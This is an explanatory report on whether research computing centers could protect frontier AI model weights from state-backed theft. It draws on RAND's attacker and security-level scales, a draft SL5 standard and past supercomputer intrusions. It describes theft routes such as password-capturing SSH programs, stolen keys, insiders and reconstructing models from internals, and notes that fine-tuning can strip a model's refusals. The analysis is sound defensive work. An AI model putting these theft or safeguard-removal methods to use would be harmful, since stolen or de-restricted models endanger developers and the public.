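# Whether university and national-laboratory computing centers can secure frontier AI weights against state attackers

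## What would a research facility be asked to protect?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The companies that build these models mostly keep them on their own machines, and outsiders can only send text over the internet and get text back. Some safety researchers need more access than that. A developer could provide it by placing a copy of the model at a host, meaning another institution, such as a university supercomputing center or a government laboratory, where scientists already share large computers. The host would then hold a model that foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal.

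### The weights

A thief would want the files that hold a large language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. To produce a word, the computer turns the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Running the model also requires its architecture, the plan for how the layers connect, but that is far harder to keep secret. An engineer can memorize it, as the research organization RAND (2024) points out, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

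A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, or two terabytes in the common two-byte format. Either version fits on a portable drive. Developers of closed models rarely publish how many weights their models have, but RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow.

RAND considers the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender, since a large transfer is easier to notice. The advantage is smaller at a research computing center, where large transfers are routine. *The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Schopf, 2026) describes how the center received 15 petabytes (15,000 terabytes) from an atmospheric research archive in Wyoming over three months. The last petabyte took four days. At that rate, a one-terabyte file transfers in under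 six minutes.

A developer cannot undo the theft of its weights. The owner of a stolen password can change it and make the stolen copy useless, but a developer cannot change weights on someone else's disk or watch what the new holder does with them. According to MIRI (2024), an institute that campaigns for strict limits on AI development, whoever has the weights can cheaply strip out the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The thief also avoids nearly all of the expense. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with the weights. These are 2024 figures for models long since overtaken, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is what makes theft attractive.

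RAND counts one certain and one arguable case in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither is a precedent for theft by a state. Both leaks became public, whereas an intelligence service would more likely keep its copy secret, and the developer might never find out. A stolen model is worth little once anyone can download a better one, so how much protection a set of weights deserves depends partly on how long that takes.

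### Why anyone proposes a host

A public interface gives researchers black-box access, meaning they choose the input and observe the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the early case against relying on it, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) restates that case for current practice. Testers can try only a small fraction of all possible prompts, so with black-box access alone they can miss a dangerous ability or a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase.

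With white-box access to a model's internals, a researcher can record activations, which are the intermediate numbers each layer produces while the model works on a prompt, and look for patterns that go with lying or honesty. The researcher can also use gradients, which measure how the output would change if an internal number changed, to search for a failure instead of guessing at prompts that might trigger it. According to Charnock and colleagues, attacks on models' internals have uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting missed. Much of that evidence comes from models whose weights are public, because those are the ones outsiders can inspect. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies no closed model whose developer provides its internal states. The paper also notes that studying how training data shaped a model often requires the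 data itself, or saved versions from earlier in training, in addition to the weights.

Still, none of this strictly requires moving the weights. A developer could keep them in-house and build a richer interface, or invite researchers to its own offices. Charnock and colleagues recommend both as ways to reduce the risk. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried a third arrangement with the UK's AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a sealed computing environment that held both the model and the institute's confidential biology questions, so neither party could see the other's secrets.

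The case for a separate host rests instead on independence and lasting access. A developer that runs the interface decides who gets access and for how long; outside evaluators of two recent Anthropic models had about a week. The developer can also retire a model that scientists still need to repeat an experiment. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposed that the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), act as a neutral host for large models. It was to serve only open models at first, with closed ones as a later ambition. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a proposal on an alignment research forum, would instead bring auditors to the weights, in guarded rooms like those intelligence agencies use. If developers offered deep and lasting access themselves, much of the scientific reason for a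 second copy would disappear. So far they have not, and they cite security as one reason. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study from the British defense institute RUSI, list exploitation by state-sponsored actors among the risks of giving outsiders access.

### Running, reading and changing a model

What a host must protect depends on what it lets researchers do. Hurel and colleagues distinguish between querying a model, reading its internals, and altering them.

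The simplest service is running the model for researchers. The host loads the weights into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. Researchers send prompts and get back text, perhaps with the probability of each token. This adds fairly little to what a developer's own interface could offer, except that the host can keep retired models available and let researchers switch off safety filters.

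Access to a model's internals can range from seeing the activations it produces for one prompt to reading every weight, which amounts to having the file. Even access without the weights carries risk. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which access to activations and gradients helped outsiders reverse-engineer parts of a model, and they warn that in some cases it might expose the weights themselves.

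Changing the weights usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on material the researcher chooses. Safety researchers use it to find out whether a model that refuses a task is capable of doing it. Fine-tuning the whole model produces a second set of weights as large as the first, which the host must also guard. If the researcher has trained the refusals away, the new weights are more dangerous than the originals.

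Researchers can do most of this work without holding the file. With NNsight, the programming interface that Bau describes, a scientist uses a laptop to write ordinary code that specifies a layer and what to record or replace there, then sends the request to the service. The service carries out those steps while the model runs and returns only the results the scientist asked to save. The complete copy stays with the host, so the host's security is very important.

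### Four places that could hold the copy

The first candidate is a university center, and the largest American example is TACC, at the University of Texas at Austin. Schopf reports that it has about 40,000 users a year from more than 400 institutions, working on some 3,000 projects, and a staff of a little over 200. Its new machine, Horizon, has 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in operation, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), as part of an NSF investment of over $400 million. Those GPUs have ample memory for a model of a trillion weights, which Bau estimates needs several terabytes. TACC (2024) chose to rent space for Horizon in a commercial data center in Round Rock, so the machine's security also depends on the landlord's staff and building. Few other campuses have comparable machines. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*,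 find that even the strongest university-owned machines tend to peak at 10 petaflops or less, a petaflop being a million billion calculations per second. They also estimate that university capacity grew about 18% a year from 2020 to 2025, against 43% at the national laboratories and 78% in industry.

Open-science national laboratories belong to the US Department of Energy, but their users are largely academic and come from around the world. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee has about 39,000 GPUs by Shu and colleagues' count and a measured speed of 1,353 petaflops. Teams from universities, companies and other countries compete for time on it. At Berkeley Lab in California, the department's NERSC center supports more than 11,000 scientists a year, according to Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025). Many of them are students. NERSC's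 *By the Numbers* (2023) reports that graduate students made up 30% of users and undergraduates 9%, and that users were spread across 46 countries.

A weapons laboratory has computers similar to those at other research centers, but its security is very different. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, was the fastest computer in the world in mid-2025, at 1,742 petaflops, and is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons so that the United States need not test them. Such laboratories run classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet and are open only to people with a security clearance, meaning that the government has investigated them and formally decided they may see secret material. The laboratories also run unclassified systems, so knowing where a machine is housed is not enough to tell how well it is protected. Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, has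 already installed an OpenAI model on its supercomputer.

Finally, a government cloud region is a group of data centers that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs for government agencies and their contractors, separate from its public cloud. The company limits who may administer the machines, commonly by nationality and background check, and the most restricted regions handle classified work with no link to the internet. A research institution would rent capacity there, and its scientists would decide what to run while the company's engineers maintained the hardware.

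### A shared supercomputer as its users meet it

University centers and open-science laboratories work in similar ways, and their routine shows where a copy of the weights would be exposed. For example, a professor applies for computing time and wins an allocation, which is a budget of hours on the machine. When a doctoral student joins the project, the professor adds her to it and the center creates her account.

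To log in from her laptop, she may use an SSH key instead of a password. The key consists of two small files, a public key stored in her account on the supercomputer and a private key kept on her laptop. When she connects, her laptop signs a message with the private key, and the supercomputer checks the signature against the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper learns nothing useful. But anyone who copies the private key file can log in as her, unless a passphrase protects it or the center requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone.

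She logs in to an internet-facing machine called a login node, which she shares with everyone else who is connected, and edits programs and prepares her work there. The heavy computing happens on separate compute nodes, which she reaches through a job scheduler, most often Slurm. She writes a short script requesting a number of nodes for a set time, and the scheduler puts it in a queue. Schopf reports that users submit 477 jobs an hour on TACC's four largest systems, and that one job may occupy up to 2,048 servers for as long as 48 hours. With a new job arriving every seven or eight seconds, no staff could read the code before it runs. A center of this kind exists to let thousands of people run programs of their own choosing on its hardware.

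Her files are on shared storage that all the login and compute nodes can reach. Software permissions keep users on one project out of another project's files. The storage is designed to be fast. Shu and colleagues give 20 to 100 gigabytes per second as typical for a university, enough to read a terabyte in under a minute. There may also be a tape archive behind the disks, and TACC's holds more than an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Schopf explains that the center does not worry about deleting old data because there is always far more recent data. That is sensible for astronomy, but with weights, a stray backup could outlive the agreement under which the host received them.

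The administrators who run these systems have accounts that override the permissions, so they can read any file and the memory of any node unless encryption prevents it. Turnover among them is high. Shu and colleagues put the median stay of a junior system administrator at a major research university at 18 months.

A hosted model could be kept apart from this traffic. Some campuses already keep medical or government-restricted data in an enclave, a separately controlled part of the system with stricter rules. Shu and colleagues describe those at Princeton and the University of Florida. Interpretability work would also push a host toward dedicated machines, because it goes best with a model that stays loaded and responds immediately. *eDIF* (2025), a proposal for a European counterpart to Bau's service, notes that general-purpose supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland are not built for that.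 But an enclave may still share administrators, buildings and login systems with the rest of the campus.

### The threats, and the question

The two most important threats are remote state operations and insiders. In a remote state operation, people working for a government break in over the network from abroad, using a stolen key or a software flaw that nobody else has discovered. An insider has legitimate access and steals the weights or helps a thief, whether willingly or through coercion or deception. Administrators at a research host have this access, and visiting researchers and the landlord's technicians may have it too, depending on what the host permits. A capable state can combine the two, for instance by having an employee plug in a device that opens a path for operators overseas.

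States differ in skill and in how badly they want a particular model, so RAND grades attackers and defenses on matching five-step scales. The question is whether any of the four hosts could protect a copy of frontier weights from a determined state, including one with an insider at the facility, while still letting researchers do the work the copy was made for.

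## What protection do frontier weights need against a state?

The matching scales for attackers and defenses come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The rest came from national security agencies, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The researchers also searched published records of real attacks. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed methods they might use to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each method was for each class.

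The feasibility scores, which run from 1 to 5, give the rough chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary security. RAND showed experts tentative scores, revised them after written comments and workshops, and settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. It then placed each defense at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack. The levels therefore rest on structured expert judgment, and RAND did not test them by attacking a facility built to meet one. It describes them as a starting point for security teams, not a compliance standard.

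### The 38 ways in

An attack vector is a method that brings a thief closer to the weights. RAND listed a vector if the researchers found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated; exploiting a flaw the vendor does not know about |
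| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee; cracking a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a login or encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A misconfigured server; a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A flaw in machine learning software; reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Crossing an air gap; reading signals that leak from equipment |
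| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment or code before it arrives |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

Strong defenses against one category of attack don't protect against the others. The theft at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of any device it is plugged into.

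Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every attacker below the level of a state operation and higher for states. An institution that has prepared well for criminals may have no defense against those eight. The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking but much less about physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence, where fewer people have direct knowledge. RAND suspects its list understates the threat, because many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

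### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The budgets are upper limits.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
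| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years | $1 billion |

The same intelligence service can run operations in either of the two highest classes, OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The class of attack a host would face therefore depends on how high a priority the host's model is for a foreign government. A host might face an OC4 operation if it holds last year's model and an OC5 operation if it holds the best model in the world.

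The classes are cumulative, so a state operation can do everything a lone insider can. An employee who steals out of resentment belongs in OC3. If a foreign service recruits that employee, the operation has the insider's access as well as the service's technicians, money and legal protection at home.

The budgets can also mislead, because a state can use its stock of undisclosed software flaws and spying tools against many targets. As RAND points out, one more break-in may cost the state far less than developing the same tools from scratch.

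### What each security level adds

SL1 relies on well-configured commercial products. At SL2, an organization applies the industry's best practices everywhere, keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and requires a physical security key to log in for sensitive work. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks. Only the next three levels matter for this question.

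| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Weights on dedicated devices under central control; access only through software that hinders copying; alerts for unusual activity | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; a delay for review | A completely isolated network with strict limits on any outside connection |
| Hardware | Suppliers chosen with security in mind | Confidential computing; special hardware at every external interface; source-code audits | Formal verification of key components; parts made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
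| Physical site | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guarding; a log of all access; no outside devices near the weights | Supervision of everyone inside; rigorous device inspections; advanced protection against leaking signals |
| Personnel | An insider-threat program; approval by several people for sensitive actions | Occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence; personal protection for key staff |
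| Testing | Continuous attack exercises, including an elite outside team with access to designs and code | Automated and manual attempts to steal the weights; testers with experience of intelligence agencies | An active search for unknown flaws in critical systems |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An SL3 defender assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. The main response is to reduce the number of people and programs that can access the weights. Staff who work with the model use a narrow software interface that lets them run it without reading out the whole weight file.

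At SL4, the defender relies on hardware instead of ordinary software to protect the most important points. For example, a limit on outgoing data has to keep working even if an intruder controls every computer behind it. Another hardware protection is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for routine use with weights.

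SL5 requires keeping the weights off any network that connects to the outside, except where the developer needs the weights to serve customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. It also judged that off-the-shelf products could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

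The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about most of what the higher levels should require. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorized access is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over capping outgoing data, which some considered an extremely useful barrier and others considered ineffective and crippling to legitimate work. Both disputes matter to a computing center that hosts weights, because its purpose is to give more people access and let them take results away.

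### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first attempt at detailed instructions for SL5. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose 100-person technical group includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants developers to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

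The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains. An overlay keeps the catalog's wording and adds stricter guidance or fills in its blanks. The catalog, for instance, tells an organization to require two people's approval for commands of its own choosing. Thiergart and colleagues direct that choice toward operations on the weights and their encryption keys, and for weight operations they require that one of the two people hold the highest level of vetting. The draft treats 43 controls in this way, drawn from ten families:

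- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- program management
- personnel security
- system and services acquisition
- supply chain risk management
- system and communications protection
- system and information integrity

The threat model is an OC5 operation against an AI company close to automating its own research. The protections therefore cover the weights, research code, training data, and outputs that a rival could use to imitate the model, and they are meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft. A university host might not need all of them, but those that concern the weights apply to any copy.

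The draft's network requirements differ most from present practice. Everything runs on an air-gapped network, which may link several sites through encrypted lines. Within it, the weights sit in smaller "Weight Enclaves," each confined to a single building. Any system that works directly on the weights must also be inside an enclave, including systems for fine-tuning and for interpretability research, which looks inside a model to explain its behavior. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave, so that a thief who has defeated every other defense still cannot get the weights out in a useful time. The draft does not specify the limit, but one terabyte would take about 116 days to transfer at 100 kilobytes per second and more than three years at 10 kilobytes per second. At the speed of the Texas center's recent archive transfer, it would take under six minutes.

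The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the results people need to take out. Text answers are small, but recordings of a model's activations can be very large, so a researcher might have to analyze them inside the enclave and take out a summary.

Thiergart and colleagues also restrict code, allowing only tested and cryptographically signed programs inside an enclave and forbidding interactive coding there. An interpretability researcher who now changes a few lines and reruns an experiment within minutes would have to submit each new program for approval.

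The draft also calls for chips that developers cannot yet buy. The GPU should be able to block access from its own server, so that an intruder who controls the server cannot read the weights in the GPU's memory. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the new Texas machine uses, this protection depends partly on the server's main processor, and the commercial security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a host that has just bought its hardware could not meet this part of the draft by changing settings.

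The rooms follow US intelligence rules for handling secret material, with no windows except where safety codes require them, and with shielding against radio leakage. Two people with the highest vetting must be present, and they escort everyone else. The paper expresses doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a state and leaves open whether government must take part. It also expresses uncertainty about whether encrypted long-distance links between enclaves would be secure. If they were not, large amounts of data would have to be moved between sites on encrypted disks.

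A host may hold secrets besides the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the know-how behind a model, such as a training method. Egress limits help protect a terabyte file of weights, but they can't stop an employee from sharing some of that know-how in conversation. Access to the weights can also reveal part of it. If a developer sends a host the design documents along with the model, the host therefore has to protect information that is harder to guard than the model.

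### How well do developers protect their own copies?

A host should be judged against the security its copy of the weights would have had at the developer, but outsiders know little about that. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She noted that no developer states its level publicly. She is well placed to judge because her task force works with the companies' security staff, but her estimate dates from May 2025 and nobody has audited it.

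*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, TIME, 2025) describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two weaknesses that could let a state steal weights. Colleagues had reported one of them on the company's internal chat, but it stayed unfixed for months. Gladstone also heard of an attack on a leading US technology company's AI data center in which intellectual property was stolen. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current practices. The details are secondhand, the sources are anonymous, and the published study redacts the technical specifics. These accounts make it hard to assume that developers were ready for a state attacker in 2025, but they cannot establish which security level any company had reached.

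Several researchers told Gladstone that security had improved over the previous year but was still completely inadequate against states. That fits Thiergart's estimate, since SL3 is meant to stop criminals and lone insiders.

Developers' safety policies commit them to less than the policies' names might suggest. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the security standard for its most capable models did not cover state programs that specifically target the company. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under those terms, a developer could build a model whose weights it cannot yet protect from a state.

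In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubt that voluntary commitments will be enough. They examined seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and compared four possible arrangements for AI. They rated self-regulation low and expected only standards enforced by a government regulator to protect against states. These are their judgments about arrangements that did not yet exist. If they are right, a host cannot treat a developer's consent to share the weights as proof that either party can defend them.

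### Can anyone stop a determined state?

The people RAND interviewed disagreed about whether high security against a state is possible. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The skeptics point out that weights are useful only while the model is running, so a government cannot seal them in a vault for decades as it can a document. While the model is in use, its weights have to sit unencrypted inside working chips, people have to send it requests and receive answers, and engineers have to repair the machines around it. A patient attacker can study each of these paths. States have also broken into places with long experience of secrecy. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear program.

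Skeptics also doubt that anyone would adopt the full set of measures. In their experience, organizations ask for the highest assurance, learn what it requires, then install something cheaper and call it equivalent. Complete isolation and tight control of every supplier seem especially likely to be replaced this way, because they would slow an AI company's work the most.

Thiergart acknowledged that the effort was probably about three years late and that no containment would hold a superhuman AI indefinitely, but she argued that defenders can still make theft far more expensive. RAND's definition of SL5 is modest too. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. One way to quantify this is to require that a top-priority effort be 80% to 90% likely to fail over two years. If the risk is the same each year, that still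 allows a yearly theft risk of roughly 5% to 11%.

Such a delay can help considerably because a stolen model loses value over time. A defense that only an OC5 operation can beat also forces a state to use one of its few top-priority efforts on this target and neglect another. But tools built for earlier operations reduce the effort needed for the next one, so the defense may burden the attacker less than it appears to.

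The skeptics are persuasive that even strong security can't guarantee protection. Known breaches of secret agencies prove that it sometimes fails, but nobody outside those agencies can say how many attempts it stopped, so the breaches are weak evidence about whether stronger measures lower the odds. The skeptics' doubt that anyone will accept the restrictions of Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level, is harder to answer. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, and according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the SL5 group is now prototyping mock data centers in coordination with AI companies. We won't know whether people will accept the restrictions until one of these centers houses a real model and people do real work in it.

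### What a second copy adds

RAND's 38 attack vectors include "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data." A thief who can reach a weaker copy elsewhere does not need to breach the developer's own machines, however well guarded they are.

Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the host a 20% chance. Nobody has measured these risks, so the figures only illustrate how two risks combine. If the risks are independent, the chance that neither copy is stolen that year is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 28%, nearly three times the developer's risk alone. Over three years at the same rates, the chance of at least one theft would be 63%, compared with 27% for the developer alone.

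A weak host adds more risk when the developer's own security is better. If the developer's yearly risk were 50%, the same host would raise the total to 60%, an increase of ten points. If the developer had cut its risk to 2%, the host would raise the total to almost 22%, an increase of almost twenty points, and nearly all of the danger would come from the second copy.

The two thefts may not be independent. The sites may run the same GPU software with the same unknown flaw, buy from the same compromised supplier, or employ one person with accounts at both. Thefts would then tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 28%, though no lower than the host's own risk of 20%. If the two thefts never happened in the same year, the chance would be 30%. Dependence between the sites therefore changes the estimate by at most eight percentage points.

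Treating the 10% and the 20% as fixed is a bigger error. A state needs only one copy and can move its people to whichever site looks easier. If that extra attention doubled the host's risk to 40%, the joint figure would rise to 46%. That figure might fall somewhat if the attackers left the developer alone. But a break-in at the host could also make the developer easier to steal from, if the intruders found login details or a connection the developer uses to send new versions of the model.

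## How have academic supercomputing centers been broken into?

Public reports describe break-ins at research computing centers from 2003 to late 2026. None of these centers is reported to have held frontier weights at the time. But the intruders went through login nodes, SSH keys and shared storage of the kind that a center hosting a model would also use, so the cases give some idea of how a thief would reach a copy of the weights held there.

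### Stakkato, 2003 to 2005

In April 2004, several American supercomputer laboratories acknowledged break-ins on the TeraGrid, a high-speed network that linked them for unclassified research. Markoff and Bergman (2005), in *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators*, reported for the New York Times that these break-ins were part of a much larger operation, in which one intruder or a small group had entered thousands of computers at universities, companies, NASA and US military sites. The main intruder called himself Stakkato.

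At each site, the intruder started with a stolen account. He looked for a machine with outdated software and used a known flaw to gain administrator control. He then replaced the SSH program with an altered copy that worked normally but recorded passwords as people typed them. At a research center, tens or hundreds of users may run the same copy of SSH from one shared computer, so one altered copy could capture all their passwords. Many of these users also had accounts at other centers, and he used their passwords to break into the next one.

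The most valuable loss that investigators confirmed was source code from Cisco, not scientific data. In May 2004, security specialists at the supercomputer laboratories were monitoring the intruder when they saw him capture passwords to computers at Cisco, which makes much of the equipment that directs internet traffic. A legitimate user had typed them on a compromised machine. The specialists warned Cisco, but he copied some of the code before the company could respond, and part of it soon appeared on a Russian website. Investigators also watched him for two days on the University of Minnesota's network, which he was using as a base. He tried to break into more than 100 locations and gained administrator control at over 50 of them.

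The evidence did not fully support some of the intruder's boasts. He claimed to have taken fighter jet blueprints from a naval air station, but its spokesman said any attempt there had been too minor to generate a report. The White Sands missile range confirmed unauthorized access but said he got only weather forecasts. He also read the defenders' messages. After a Berkeley graduate student called him a "quaint hacker" in a note to system administrators, he deleted her files and a year and a half of her email.

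Nixon (2013) investigated break-ins at research centers and, in the talk *Our Current Threat Environment*, counts more than 1,000 sites compromised over 18 months and millions in damage. Investigators traced the attacks to the university network in Uppsala, Sweden, where the authorities charged a 16-year-old. According to Nixon, a court convicted the teenager of six intrusions and suspended his sentence because of his age.

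### The same method in 2011

On the evening of June 23, 2011, an intruder gained administrator control of a login node on Titan, a cluster at the University of Oslo. Within ten minutes the intruder had installed an altered SSH program that recorded passwords. The intruder took over a second login node less than three hours later, and Titan's master node three weeks after that. Nixon, who investigated the case, logged in to the compromised machine no earlier than August 10, so the program may have collected passwords for about seven weeks.

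The intruder had tampered with the system logs. The investigators combined what remained with records of network traffic and found the likely source, an account belonging to a user from a European astrophysics facility. That facility was more badly compromised than Oslo. Many machines in its department had altered SSH programs, and more machines were compromised at its experiment site. Nixon helped its staff look for further victims, and they found three or four large astrophysics sites around the world before they ran out of leads. He does not say who was responsible.

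The intrusion spread through a scientific collaboration. Astrophysicists who work together hold accounts at each other's institutions, and Nixon assumed from the start that other sites serving the same users were also compromised. A center hosting frontier weights would have to assume that its visiting researchers' laptops and home departments' computers are compromised too, because it doesn't manage them.

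In another case, at the end of 2011, an intruder used the European grid, a network of research computing sites that pool their machines, to reach systems in Poland, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany, Korea and Japan. The intruder again replaced SSH programs and stole passwords. The many victims included KPN, the largest Dutch telephone company. Police eventually caught the intruder, a Dutch 16-year-old.

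In 2013, Nixon said that 90% of past incidents in his community came from stolen or weak SSH credentials. Intruders who then gained administrator control almost always used either a stolen administrator password or a known flaw with an available fix. His slides give no count behind the 90%, so it is best read as an experienced investigator's estimate, and it covers only incidents that somebody noticed. He concluded that the main threat was "a sixteen-year-old kid using tactics from the previous decade," and that research centers ought to be able to handle such an attacker.

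Teenagers who kept up their attacks for months don't fit exactly into RAND's two lowest attacker classes, but they were far less capable than a state agency. They still gained administrator control of shared research machines, which would have let them copy any unencrypted file those machines could read.

### May 2020

In May 2020 a coordinated attack forced supercomputers offline across Europe. The German sites affected included the Jülich research center, clusters in Baden-Württemberg and the supercomputing center in Munich. In Britain the intruders exploited the login nodes of ARCHER, the national research supercomputer in Edinburgh. *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER's login nodes exploited in cyber-attack* (Dissent, 2020) relays a report from The Register that ARCHER's staff had to replace every user's password and SSH keys, and that the National Cyber Security Centre,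 part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, was understood to be investigating.

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives the fullest account from inside one center, going through the incident at the University of Bath almost hour by hour. James Davenport led the university's response. Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users, half of them students, and no IT staff were on campus because of the pandemic.

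The first warning arrived at 11:23 pm on Monday, May 11, when Balena's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about "issues" at ARCHER. The subject line didn't suggest an emergency. A small team started work on the incident early the next afternoon, and by 4:16 pm they knew that one of the accounts involved could connect onward to Balena. At 6:04 pm the system administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained administrator control, but recommended blocking outgoing connections, and Davenport agreed three minutes later. On Wednesday morning Davenport discovered that the incident emails were going to spam. That afternoon the system administrator revised the earlier assessment about administrator control, and at 3:27 pm told users that the cluster was offline.

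The warning had traveled through private contacts. Jülich told the German branch of the supercomputer maker Cray, which told the British branch, which told ARCHER. Bath heard because its manager belonged to a working group for larger British machines. Davenport complains that this group kept information to itself and that universities without a member in it were much worse off. Bath had no incident plan for its cluster.

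Balena returned to service on May 22, nine days after it went offline. The team still did not know how the intruders had gained administrator control, so it could not be sure that the updated system was safe. On May 19 Davenport had told a senior colleague that there was evidence the hackers had done preparatory work, but none showing whether they had taken anything. Investigators could not rule out that a program had recorded passwords, so everyone active on the cluster between May 3 and May 15 had to change their main university password.

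Davenport says that people without access to classified information still don't know what the attack exploited, but he thinks it was probably a zero-day, a flaw that had no fix yet. Press analyses in 2020 instead named a known flaw in Linux, the operating system these clusters run. If they were right, prompt updates would have kept the intruders from gaining administrator control, though not from logging in with stolen keys. Bath updated its machine about once a year, partly because jobs could run for a week. If Davenport is right, faster updates would not have helped, and the intruders were probably more capable than the teenagers of 2005 and 2011. Both accounts could be true at different sites. Davenport had better evidence about Bath than the press did, but he infers a zero-day from what investigators failed to find there, which is weak evidence.

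The motive is also disputed. On May 16 the technology site ZDNet reported that the hackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money through heavy computation. Mining is a plausible reason to break into a supercomputer, and Nixon's 2013 list of typical intruders included people who wanted free machines for it. Davenport and some of his colleagues suspected that the mining was camouflage, but Davenport offers no direct evidence of another purpose. Mining is an odd disguise for a spy because heavy use of a busy machine tends to attract attention, although staff who find it may stop looking for anything else. On the public evidence, mining is the simpler explanation. The motive matters less to a host than the access, because an intruder with administrator control could have copied a weight file even if the original plan was to earn money.

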